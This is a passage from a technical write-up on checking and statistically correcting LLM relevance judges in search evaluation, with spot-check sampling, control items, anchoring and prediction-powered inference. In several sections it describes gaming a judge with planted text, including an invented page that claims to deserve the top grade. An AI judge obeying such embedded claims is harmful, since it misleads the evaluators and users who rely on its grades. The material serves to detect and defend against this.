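Suppose 100 documents in a pool of 5,000 (2%) contain planted text. A random sample of 100 documents has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 149 has a 95% chance. If all 100 are among one system's top 500 results, they make up 20% of those results, and a random sample of 14 from those results is enough for a 95% chance.

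Even if a spot-check includes a document with planted text, the checker may not recognise a pattern. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o disagreed with the assessors on 21% of passages on the two-value scale. At that rate, a hundred random checks would turn up about 20 ordinary disagreements, along with about two documents with planted text. A checker could easily mistake those two for ordinary disagreements. Three similar cases would be harder to dismiss, but there is only a 32% chance of finding at least three in a hundred checks.

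| Where people check | Share affected | Checks for a 95% chance of one case | Checks for a 95% chance of three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 2% | 149 | 313 |
| One system's top results | 20% | 14 | 30 |

These figures assume that the checker always notices the error. If people notice it only 70% of the time, the 149 checks become 213.

### Choosing what to check

The 14 checks are enough only if organisers know which system to look at. A few signs can help them choose.

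High machine grades are a good place to start because judges are more often wrong when they call a passage relevant. The precision figures that Alaofi and colleagues report for the basic prompt give these error rates:

| Judge | Wrong when it said "non-relevant" | Wrong when it said "relevant" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6% | 51% |
| Command R+ | 2% | 61% |

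Part of the difference comes from the sample, in which 67% of the passages were non-relevant, so a judge that called everything non-relevant would have been wrong only 33% of the time. GPT-4o also called about two thirds of the passages non-relevant, so its errors among those passages add up to about 11% of the whole sample, slightly more than the 10% from false positives. A spot-check for every kind of error therefore has to include low grades, but a check for gaming can mostly leave them for later, since planted text and ranking with the judge both depend on getting high grades.

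Documents that only one system returned are also worth checking by hand, because if the judge overrates one, only that system benefits. A better system will also find relevant documents that the others missed, so a document isn't suspicious just because only one system returned it.

If people have graded all the results for some queries, organisers can also look for systems that rank much higher with machine grades than with human ones. Clarke's run uwc1 would have stood out. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz et al.) reports scores of 0.81 with UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 with human grades for what appears to be the same run. A large difference is a reason to read the system's results but does not prove gaming, because runs in the middle of a ranking can move many places by chance when there are only a few dozen queries.

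Checks aimed at suspicious documents find more errors than random ones would, so their error rate doesn't apply to the whole pool. Organisers need some random checks as well, to estimate the overall rate and to find problems they didn't think to look for.

### Control items

Spot-checks can find only the errors that are in the pool. To learn how a judge would handle a trick that nobody has tried yet, organisers can give it control items, which are documents whose correct grades they know. Some invented examples for the query "how long to hard-boil an egg" follow.

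| Control item | Correct grade | What a wrong grade suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random words with the query in the middle | 0 | The judge rewards matching words |
| A page on car batteries that claims to deserve the top grade | 0 | The judge believes claims about grades |
| A history of egg timers with the query as its heading | 1 | The judge takes a heading for an answer |
| "Simmer for ten minutes, then cool in iced water" | 3 | The judge misses answers that don't repeat the query |
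| An ordinary page devoted to the boiling time | 3 | The judge has become too strict |

The ordinary page matters because a judge could correctly grade every item that deserves a 0 by giving everything a 0. A cautious prompt can make a judge harder to fool but worse at normal grading, and organisers would miss that if they tested only the trick items.

Organisers can know the correct grade for a control item in several ways. Random words are irrelevant by construction, as in the original gullibility tests. For real documents, organisers can use those that several people graded the same. *NormasTCU*, for instance, has 437 query–document pairs to which every human annotator gave the same grade. Organisers can also have the judge grade one document twice, with and without added text that is useless to the searcher. Any rise in the grade is an error, even if people would disagree about the original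 grade.

Evaluators need to rerun the control items whenever the model or the prompt changes. Thomas and colleagues tested paraphrased prompts and concluded that unpredictable changes in quality make trusted human labels more necessary. Dietz and colleagues add that companies may update or retire a model without notice, so it is safer to rerun the items on a schedule too.

A handful of control items of each kind is too few. If a judge fails on 5% of documents that use a certain trick, a test needs 59 different items to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. A judge that passes all of 20 items could still have a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

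Control items test only for tricks their writers thought of. Builders can also train against items they have seen, so organisers should keep some secret and replace them regularly. Dietz and colleagues propose making this part of an annual competition in which some participants submit altered documents to test both the search systems and the judges.

Even a perfect result on the control items says nothing about circularity, which only human grades on the system's own results can reveal.

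### The assisted procedures at TREC 2024

The TREC 2024 study by Upadhyay and colleagues tested two ways of combining UMBRELA with human assessors. In both, UMBRELA removed every passage it graded 0, and the assessors judged the rest. In the filtering procedure, the assessors worked without seeing UMBRELA's grades. In the post-editing procedure, they saw the passages grouped and labeled by UMBRELA's grade and could change any grade.

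| | Fully manual | Filtering | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 27 | 29 | 30 |
| Average pool per query | 332 | 305 | 332 |
| Passages left for assessors | 332 | 188 | 195 |
| Reduction | None | 38% | 41% |
| Tau with UMBRELA's ranking, scores averaged over queries | 0.890 | 0.885 | 0.867 |
| Tau with UMBRELA's ranking, average of separate queries | 0.553 | 0.616 | 0.718 |

Filtering and post-editing reduced grading by about 40%, but their rankings agreed with the fully manual ranking no better than UMBRELA's did, as measured by tau on nDCG@20. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the extra human work has no obvious benefit over automatic grading.

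The comparison was harder for the assisted procedures than for UMBRELA, which graded the same 27 queries as the fully manual procedure. The assisted grades came from other queries. Systems do better on some queries than on others, so even perfect human grades for 30 other queries would have produced a somewhat different ranking. The study found no evidence that human help improves the ranking, but because the queries differed, it is weak evidence that human help makes no difference.

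It is even less informative about gaming. The two ranks of uwc1 differ by 23 places. If one of the 77 runs moves that far and the others keep their order, only 23 of the 2,926 pairs change order, and tau changes by 0.016. An assisted procedure could have ranked a run like uwc1 exactly right without producing a noticeable improvement in these results.

Filtering should protect quite well against inflated grades. A document that fools the judge gets a grade above 0, so it stays in the pool, and an assessor who hasn't seen the judge's grade replaces it with a new one. In the TREC study, 188 passages per query survived the filter, and assessors graded 52 of them (28%) as 0. But nobody sees the relevant passages that the judge wrongly graded 0. People could grade a sample of the discarded passages to estimate how many there are.

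Post-editing has the same advantage as long as the displayed grades don't sway the assessors. The assessors didn't accept every grade, since they graded 24% of the passages they saw as 0, lowered 182 from a 3 to a 2, and raised 75 from a 1 to a 3. But their grades agreed with UMBRELA's ranking more closely than the grades from filtering did, with an average tau of 0.718 compared with 0.616. A tendency to stay near the displayed grades, which Upadhyay and colleagues describe as an anchor, could explain this. The difference could also be due to chance, since the two groups had different queries.

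Grouping the passages by grade may also have affected the judgments, since people's standards shift with the documents they have just read. *NeuCLIRTech* (2026), a test collection of Chinese technical abstracts, used a better method for getting independent grades. Its assessors had an hour of training in judging relevance and then saw the documents in random order.

*LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) found a clearer benefit from combining people and models. Its method uses a model to help choose which documents people should grade, and on four older TREC collections it did better than the alternatives at almost any budget. The experiments didn't involve attempts to game a judge either, but they suggest that the choice of documents affects how useful human grading is.

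### When the human grade is wrong

A disagreement between an LLM judge and a human assessor doesn't show which one made the mistake. Upadhyay and colleagues had no time or money for a second assessor in the TREC 2024 study, so they couldn't compare UMBRELA's disagreements with the assessors to disagreements between two human assessors.

*NormasTCU* had several human grades for each document, on a scale from 0 to 2, and checked how often a machine grade fell within their range. If three people grade a document 0, 0 and 1, a machine grade of 1 is within the range, but it would count as an error against the humans' rounded average of 0. Every model gave fewer 0s than any of the human annotators, so the models would still have looked lenient compared with the most lenient annotator.

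People can also be misled by matching words, or by their absence. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", one NIST assessor gave the top grade to a document about cancer in people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA gave it a 0, and Upadhyay and colleagues agree with that grade. For a query about what Marius changed in the Roman empire, an assessor rejected a document that UMBRELA had given a 3. The document described Marius accurately in a series of clues without naming him.

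In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) argue that such oversights are common. They had GPT-5.1 grade the passages of the 2019 Deep Learning track with reasoning turned on. For 94 passages that people had graded 0, the model gave a grade of 3. Benescu and de Jong read all 94 and concluded that people had misgraded 89. For the query "difference between a mcdouble and a double cheeseburger", for example, an assessor had given a 0 to a passage that begins "One slice of cheese instead of two."

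That count is probably too high. Benescu and de Jong knew both grades when they reread the passages, and they were looking for evidence of this kind of human error. One of the 89 passages says that a share of something grew "steadily and monotonically" from one election to the next. They count it as a perfect answer to "example of monotonic function", which seems generous. They also didn't reread the far more common cases where people gave a 0 and the model gave a 1. Reasoning made the model more lenient overall, raising its average grade from 1.03 to 1.23, compared with 0.79 for people.

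Even if they were right about only half of the 94, a spot-check that counted every disagreement as the judge's mistake would have greatly exaggerated the number of serious false positives. A second person who doesn't know either grade should decide these cases, or at least the ones with widely different grades.

### Anchoring on the machine grade

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first value one sees. The best recent evidence that machine labels cause anchoring is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and chose the themes that applied, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, either as text or already highlighted on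 the form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a majority vote determined its final labels.

The suggestions strongly influenced the workers and changed the distribution of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues then used the assisted labels as the answer key, the models' measured performance rose significantly. In a retrieval evaluation, the same effect would make a judge look more accurate because people had copied its grades.

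The workers felt more confident with suggestions, but they weren't faster. On the New York data, they averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. They also failed about as many basic comprehension checks with suggestions as without, so an organiser relying on such checks would have seen no sign of a problem.

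The effect could be smaller in a TREC evaluation, because choosing themes is more subjective than grading relevance and crowd workers may be easier to sway than NIST's assessors. It should be largest for borderline documents, where more than one grade seems reasonable.

If assessors have to see the machine grades, organisers can test whether they are still paying attention. Dietz and colleagues suggest showing some deliberately wrong grades and rewarding assessors who catch them. These items reveal anchoring because an assessor can't get them right by copying the machine. Even five are useful, since an assessor who accepts half of the wrong grades has only a 3% chance of catching all five. The planted grades have to be plausible, because anyone would notice a grade of 3 on a page of gibberish, and organisers must remove them from the final data.

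*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise the independence of LLM judges, so a model that checks another model's grades should, like a human checker, grade the document before it sees those grades.

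## Sampling designs that measure and correct the judge's errors

Organisers can correct a system's score for the LLM judge's errors, including errors on documents that nobody checked, by having people regrade a sample of documents. This works only if the organisers choose the sample at random and know each document's chance of selection.

### The correction formula

Suppose a judge has graded N documents. Let m be a document's machine grade, q the probability that organisers pick the document for human grading, and h the human grade it gets if they do. The corrected average grade is

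estimate = mean(m) + (1/N) × Σ (h − m)/q,

where the sum covers the documents in the human sample. Dividing by q makes each checked document count for others that organisers could have picked. With q = 0.1, one checked document counts for ten.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over all the samples organisers could have drawn. A document enters the sample with probability q and adds (h − m)/q when it does, so on average it adds q × (h − m)/q, or h − m. Summing over all N documents and dividing by N gives an average correction of mean(h) − mean(m). Adding this to the machine average, mean(m), leaves mean(h), the average grade that people would have given. This holds for any judge, even a lenient, biased or random one.

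If every document has the same chance of selection, the formula becomes the average machine grade plus the average of h − m in the sample. Either way, the formula corrects towards the grades these assessors would have given, so it can't remove the assessors' mistakes.

### Correcting the scores of A and B

In the invented comparison from earlier, A has a true precision of 0.60 and B has 0.50, but the judge scores them 0.62 and 0.65 because it marks more of B's non-relevant documents as relevant. Suppose the judge has graded everything the two systems returned, so its averages have no sampling error. Suppose also that people grade 100 random documents from each system.

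As in the earlier spot-check, a typical sample from A contains 8 false positives, where h − m is −1, and 6 misses, where it is +1. The correction is −2/100, or −0.02, and A's score becomes 0.60. A typical sample from B has 20 false positives and 5 misses. The correction is −0.15 and B's score becomes 0.50, so A now correctly ranks above B.

Real samples vary around these values. The variance of h − m is the share of documents with an error minus the square of the average error, which is 0.14 − 0.02² = 0.140 for A and 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.228 for B. The difference between the two corrections is 0.13, and its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is

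√((0.140 + 0.228)/100) = 0.061.

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.12. With a hundred grades per system, the test would therefore detect that the judge favours B in only about 57% of samples, a percentage known as its power. Researchers commonly aim for a power of 80%, which requires the number of human grades per system to be about 7.85 times the sum of the two variances, divided by the square of the difference.

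| What organisers want to show | Difference | Human grades per system for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| The judge favours B | 0.13 | 170 |
| A is better than B, using corrected machine grades | 0.10 | 290 |
| A is better than B, using human grades alone | 0.10 | 385 |

The machine grades save about a quarter of the human work. With 100 human grades per system and no machine grades, the standard error of the difference in precision would be 0.070 instead of 0.061. Detecting a true gap of 0.02 would still require people to grade roughly 7,200 documents per system, if the judge's errors stayed about the same. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning samples of this kind.

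### Samples that give the wrong correction

Suppose people check only the documents that the judge called relevant, as they might when looking for gaming. In every 100 of B's documents, the judge calls 65 relevant, and 20 of those are false positives, so the average error among the 65 is −20/65, or −0.31. If organisers applied that error to all of B's documents, they would estimate B's precision as 0.65 − 0.31 = 0.34 instead of 0.50.

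Weighting the checks correctly raises the estimate only to 0.45. Documents that the judge called non-relevant have no chance of selection (q = 0), so the sample can't include the 5 relevant ones among them. Every document needs at least a small chance of selection.

A convenience sample consists of whatever human grades are available, such as those for queries that assessors finished before a deadline. Nobody knows q for these documents. If assessors finish the easy queries first, the correction will reflect the judge's errors on easy queries. In the 2025 RAG Track, assessors covered 22 of the 105 narratives. Their grades can safely correct the scores on the other 83 only if the 22 were chosen at random.

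### Checking some documents more often

Stratified sampling divides the documents into groups and takes a random sample from each. For every 100 documents checked from B, for example, people could grade 65 that the judge called relevant and 35 that it called non-relevant. The sample then always has the same mix of the judge's labels as B's full set of documents, and chance affects only the number of judge errors found in each group. Doing this for both systems reduces the number of grades needed to show that A is better from about 290 per system to about 240.

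Organisers can also give suspicious documents a higher chance of being sampled. Suppose a system returned 1,000 documents and the judge wrongly judged 60 of them relevant. Forty of the errors are among 100 documents that contain the query word for word, and the other 20 are among the remaining 900.

| Chance of selection, 100 suspicious documents | Chance of selection, other 900 | Documents people grade, on average | Standard error of the correction |
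|---|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | 0.093 | 93 | 0.024 |
| 0.30 | 0.07 | 93 | 0.019 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 93 | 0.032 |

The middle row is as precise as an equal-probability sample of about 143 documents. The last row is less precise than equal-probability sampling because each error found among the 900 counts fifty times, so the correction depends heavily on whether the sample includes one. The formula is unbiased in all three cases, so a poor guess about where the errors are only makes the estimate noisier.

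### Grades from the same query

The sample sizes above assume that grades are independent. But a judge that misreads an ambiguous query may overrate several documents for that query at once, so ten grades from one query provide less information about the judge than ten grades from ten queries.

If people grade k documents per query, and the errors on two documents from the same query have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

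1 + (k − 1) × ρ.

With ten documents per query and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The 290 grades per system would then be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and organisers would need about 550 grades from 55 queries. At the same correlation, the roughly 9,000 grades that NIST's assessors gave to 27 queries in the TREC 2024 study would be equivalent to only about 260. The 0.1 is an invented value, but organisers can estimate the actual correlation from their own sample. Comparing both systems on the same queries recovers some of the lost precision, since a misread query often inflates both scores.

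Confidence intervals also have to take the queries into account, because an ordinary bootstrap over single grades would make them too narrow. A cluster bootstrap instead draws whole queries at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result thousands of times to see how much it varies. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), which examines how LLM judges use rating scales, redraws whole articles or questions, rather than individual judge calls, 2,000 times.

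### Why nDCG needs extra care

The formula works for averages and weighted sums, including DCG, but not directly for nDCG. In the first worked example, three documents had true grades of 0, 3 and 2, and the judge gave the first one a 3. The DCG was 2.89 using the true grades and 5.89 using the judge's. Suppose people check one of the three documents, chosen at random, so q is 1/3.

| Document checked | Corrected DCG | Best possible DCG from the grades at hand | Corrected nDCG |
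|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.89 − 9.00 = −3.11 | 4.26 | −0.73 |
| Second | 5.89 | 5.89 | 1.00 |
| Third | 5.89 | 5.89 | 1.00 |
| Average | 2.89 | | 0.42 |

The DCG estimates average to the true value, although none of them is close to it and one is impossible. The nDCG estimates average 0.42, while the true value is 0.68. nDCG divides the estimated DCG by an estimate of the best possible DCG, and this ratio can be biased even when the numerator is unbiased. The best possible DCG also depends on documents that the system never returned, so errors elsewhere in the pool affect the score too.

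Average precision has a similar problem because it divides by the total number of relevant documents. *A simple and efficient sampling method for estimating AP and NDCG* (Yilmaz, Kanoulas and Aslam, 2008) presents ways to estimate both scores from a sample of grades.

When an LLM judge has graded everything, organisers can avoid the ratio problem by sampling whole queries. People grade the full pool for each sampled query, which gives its human nDCG without estimation. The organisers then average human nDCG minus machine nDCG over the sampled queries and add the result to the machine average for all queries. The drawback is the amount of human grading, since pools in the TREC 2024 study contained about 332 passages per query.

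### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, is a general method for combining a small human-labelled sample with many machine predictions. When every item has the same probability of being selected for human labelling, the method gives the same estimate of an average as the correction formula.

Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, applied it to search, using queries as the sampling unit. They assume that the queries are independent draws from the same source, and that the estimate roughly follows a normal distribution. If people grade n queries and the judge grades N, the squared standard error is

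(variance of the judge's error)/n + (variance of the judge's scores)/N.

The second part reflects how well the machine-graded queries represent all the queries searchers might enter. It disappears if organisers care only about the fixed set of queries in a test collection, as in the example with A and B.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on human grades alone. In the earlier example of a specialised collection, only 10% of a system's results are relevant, t is 0.9 and f is 0.2. The variance of h − m is then 0.161, compared with 0.090 for the human grades alone. Organisers who used the correction would need 79% more human grades for the same precision than if they ignored the judge.

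A later version called PPI++ solves this by multiplying every machine grade by a number λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's grades from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. In the specialised collection, the best value is about 0.32, which reduces the number of human grades needed by 22% compared with ignoring the judge. The estimate is unbiased for any λ that organisers fix in advance, but choosing λ from the sample adds a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

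### How many human-graded queries it takes

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested their intervals on the Deep Learning tracks from 2019 to 2022 and the 2004 Robust track. As the judge, they used FLAN-UL2 with simple prompts, an open model that was far from the strongest at the time. They estimated the DCG@10 of one system, BM25, and repeated each test 500 times to measure how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

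| Method | Human-graded queries needed, Deep Learning | Human-graded queries needed, Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap on human grades alone | At least 40 | Just short of the target with 100 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Fewer than 20 | Fewer than 40 |
| Conformal risk control | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 50 |

Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that both new methods need as few as 30 human-graded queries, though the Deep Learning data support this better than the Robust data do. Compared with using human grades alone, prediction-powered inference gave wider intervals on the Deep Learning data and intervals of about the same width on the Robust data. This is probably because the experiment used no λ, so errors by a fairly weak judge went into the estimate at full weight. The benefit in this test was that people could trust the intervals with fewer human grades.

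Conformal risk control gave the narrowest intervals of the three. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible grades to compute an optimistic and a pessimistic version of each judgment. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to grades 0, 1, 2 and 3, for an average grade of 0.8. Removing 0.5 of the probability from the bottom of the scale and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives an optimistic average of 1.6. Removing 0.2 from the top and rescaling gives a pessimistic average of about 0.4. The method uses the human-graded queries to find how much probability to remove so that the resulting range contains the true score often enough.

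This method can also put an interval around a single query's score, and it reports failure if there are too few human-graded queries to support one. It requires that the human-graded queries come from the same source as the others. The judge's confidence doesn't have to be accurate, but the intervals would be less informative if that confidence were nearly the same for right and wrong grades, as it was in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

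When the researchers distorted the judge's probabilities, both methods still met the 95% target on average. Once the distortion was strong enough to reverse the judge's preferences, both methods' intervals became wider than those from human grades alone.

### Tests on shopping searches

Two Amazon papers from 2026 use PPI++ to estimate precision. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) estimated the share of relevant products in the top four results, using 30 human-graded queries from a public collection of Amazon shopping searches. The judges were Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024. They dropped products that were merely substitutes or complements, which removed the hardest cases.

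Adding Sonnet's grades for 60,000 more queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, according to the paper's text and Divekar's short summary, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). Increasing the number of human-graded queries from 30 to about 48 would have the same effect. However, another table in the original paper lists 4.45 for Sonnet with the same 60,000 queries, which would be no improvement, as well as 3.45 with only 300 extra queries and 3.67 with 3,000. More machine-graded queries shouldn't make the estimate less precise, so these differences may be due to chance. The paper's charts use 50 random samples of human-graded queries, and a standard error calculated from 50 samples is uncertain by about 10%.

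Chance may also explain the reported bias figures. Divekar reports a bias of 0.29 with Haiku, 0.70 with Sonnet and 1.04 with human grades alone. A random human sample has no bias by construction, so its figure of 1.04 is noise, and the other two figures can be expected to contain about as much.

Both papers find that 3,000 machine-graded queries are nearly as useful as 60,000, which agrees with the standard error formula. With 30 human-graded queries, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small human sample, and extra machine grades can't reduce that part.

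The method was also tested in an Indian shopping app, where Claude 3 Sonnet rewrote queries that mixed Hindi and English. Experts graded results for 100 queries in two hours, and the judge graded results for another 8,400. The estimate ranked two rewriting prompts above the existing search, and a live experiment confirmed the order, with daily sales up 4.07% for the better prompt. The human grades alone may have been enough, since they also put that prompt ahead of the existing search, with 65.7% of the top four results relevant compared with 61.1%.

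### Why one shared correction fails

If organisers can't afford a human sample for every system and apply one average correction to all of them, the ranking stays the same. For A and B, the average of −0.02 and −0.15 is −0.085. Subtracting 0.085 from both scores gives 0.535 for A and 0.565 for B, so the wrong system still wins. A correction based on shared values of t and f can't change the order either, because it raises or lowers equal scores by the same amount.

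The scores Oosterhuis and colleagues report for the Deep Learning data show how large the problem can be. Each row is a different ordering of BM25's top 100 passages.

| Ordering | DCG@10, human grades | DCG@10, machine grades | Machine score after BM25's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25's own order | 8.25 | 12.93 | 8.25 |
| Sorted by the judge | 12.81 | 23.73 | 19.05 |
| Sorted by the human grades | 19.00 | 17.44 | 12.76 |

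The judge overrates BM25 by 4.68 points. Subtracting that amount from the scores of the other two runs, one sorted by the judge's grades and one in the perfect human order, gives each almost exactly the score that the other should have. These two runs are extreme cases, but a correction most needs to handle runs that rank with the official judge.

Organisers can correct each system's scores separately using one random sample of the whole pool, graded by people, because each grade counts for every system that returned the document. When organisers compare the precision of two similar systems, the judge's errors on documents that both returned cancel out, so human grading can concentrate on the documents that only one returned.

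### Estimating favouritism with a regression

A regression can save human grades by estimating one error for a whole group of systems instead of a separate correction for each. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used this approach to test whether LLM judges favour their own written answers. In simplified form, their model is

judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias.

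The self-bias term applies when a model judges its own answer, and the family term when it judges an answer from a related model. In one of their illustrations, the slope is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25, so if humans score two answers 0.50, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

The human scores help show whether a judge that rates its own answers highly is biased or writes better answers. The researchers collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models, all from 2023 and 2024, and had three trained people grade each answer. The same nine models also acted as judges. After the regression accounted for the human scores, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The effects were small, but about as large as the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and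 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This method assumes more than a random-sample correction does. The regression has to describe the judge's behaviour correctly, and any other preference that the judge has but people don't could look like self-bias. Noisy human scores can also understate a better model's advantage, and the rest of that advantage then appears as favouritism. The graders' average agreement beyond chance was only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. The main results held when scores from unrelated LLM judges replaced the human ones.

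For search, a similar term could estimate how much the judge favours runs that re-rank with its own model family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend stratifying human samples by model family, which would work for runs too. Both approaches require organisers to know which model family each run uses, and a team might not disclose this.

Organisers still need human grades even if LLM judges make more comparisons. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that fifteen judges had different biases, some preferring the first of two answers and others the second. It concludes that a judge's comparisons can't separate bias from real quality without an extra assumption, and recommends trusted reference items or a paired design. Combining two judges under a single bias term made the results worse because their biases differed.

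### Letting the judge choose what people grade

*LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* presents LARA, a method that assigns human assessors to the documents where the LLM judge is least certain. LARA measures certainty by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely grades. If the judge gives a document a 51% chance of being relevant and a 49% chance of being non-relevant, the gap is 0.02, and a person assesses that document before one with a gap of 0.90.

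The model's raw probabilities are often wrong, so LARA corrects them with a logistic regression. It updates the regression after each new human grade, then chooses the next document for a human to grade. When the budget for human grading runs out, LARA uses the corrected probabilities to grade the remaining documents.

The tests used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, as the judge. The TREC-8 collection, from 1999, has 131 systems and 86,829 graded documents. Ranking the systems by the judge's grades alone gave a tau of 0.788 with the full human ranking and put one system 99 places too low. The brackets in the table show the largest drop for any system.

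| Share of documents that people grade | Human grades only, ordinary pooling | Random documents, judge's grades for the rest | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 (about 1,360) | 0.699 (88) | 0.789 (97) | 0.882 (50) |
| 1/16 (about 5,430) | 0.882 (22) | 0.797 (94) | 0.904 (20) |
| 1/2 (about 43,400) | 0.982 (6) | 0.898 (73) | 0.977 (9) |

LARA is a clear improvement when people can grade only a small share of the documents, but its lead disappears when they can grade half. The lead also depends on the quality of the judge. On TREC-7, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge and people grading one document in 16, LARA's tau was 0.756, while ordinary pooling reached 0.879 with the same amount of human work.

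In the column for random documents, each human grade replaces one machine grade and changes nothing else. The correction formula would also use those human grades to estimate the errors in all the documents nobody checked. The paper doesn't compare LARA with such a correction, so its results for random documents aren't evidence against random sampling combined with the formula.

LARA has two weaknesses as a defence against gaming. It never deliberately checks a document that the judge is confident about, and planted text may well make a judge confident. The logistic regression treats documents with the same probabilities alike, whichever system returned them, so the error can still differ between systems.

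Its choice of documents isn't random either, so q is unknown or zero and the human grades can't support an unbiased correction. Organisers could reserve part of the budget for a random sample, or make uncertain documents more likely to be picked without excluding the others. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) extends prediction-powered inference to samples in which earlier labels influence what people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most of the later work still assumes independent or fixed sampling. It develops a method for ranking language models when earlier human preferences determine which pair people compare next.

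### New judges and new systems

If a company updates the judge's model, organisers can reuse the human sample drawn to check the old version. They can run the new version on the same documents, compare its grades with the existing human ones and calculate a new correction without any more human grading.

A new system returns different documents, and the correction formula doesn't cover those that earlier systems never returned, because they had no chance of selection. Divekar similarly warns that the correction may get worse as queries change over time.

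In the earlier case, training on the judge's grades raised system B's true precision from 0.50 to 0.55 but its machine score from 0.55 to 0.675. A human-graded sample drawn before the training would give a correction of −0.05. Applying that correction to the new version gives 0.625, which wrongly puts B ahead of A, whose true precision is 0.60. A fresh sample from the new version would give, on average, a correction of −0.125 and the right score of 0.55.

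Grading a few dozen documents probably wouldn't reveal the problem. Even if the organisers knew the old correction exactly, people would need to grade about 300 of the new version's documents to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The organisers should also draw the sample after teams submit their runs, because a builder who knew in advance which documents people would grade could make sure those were good and rely on the judge's mistakes for the rest.
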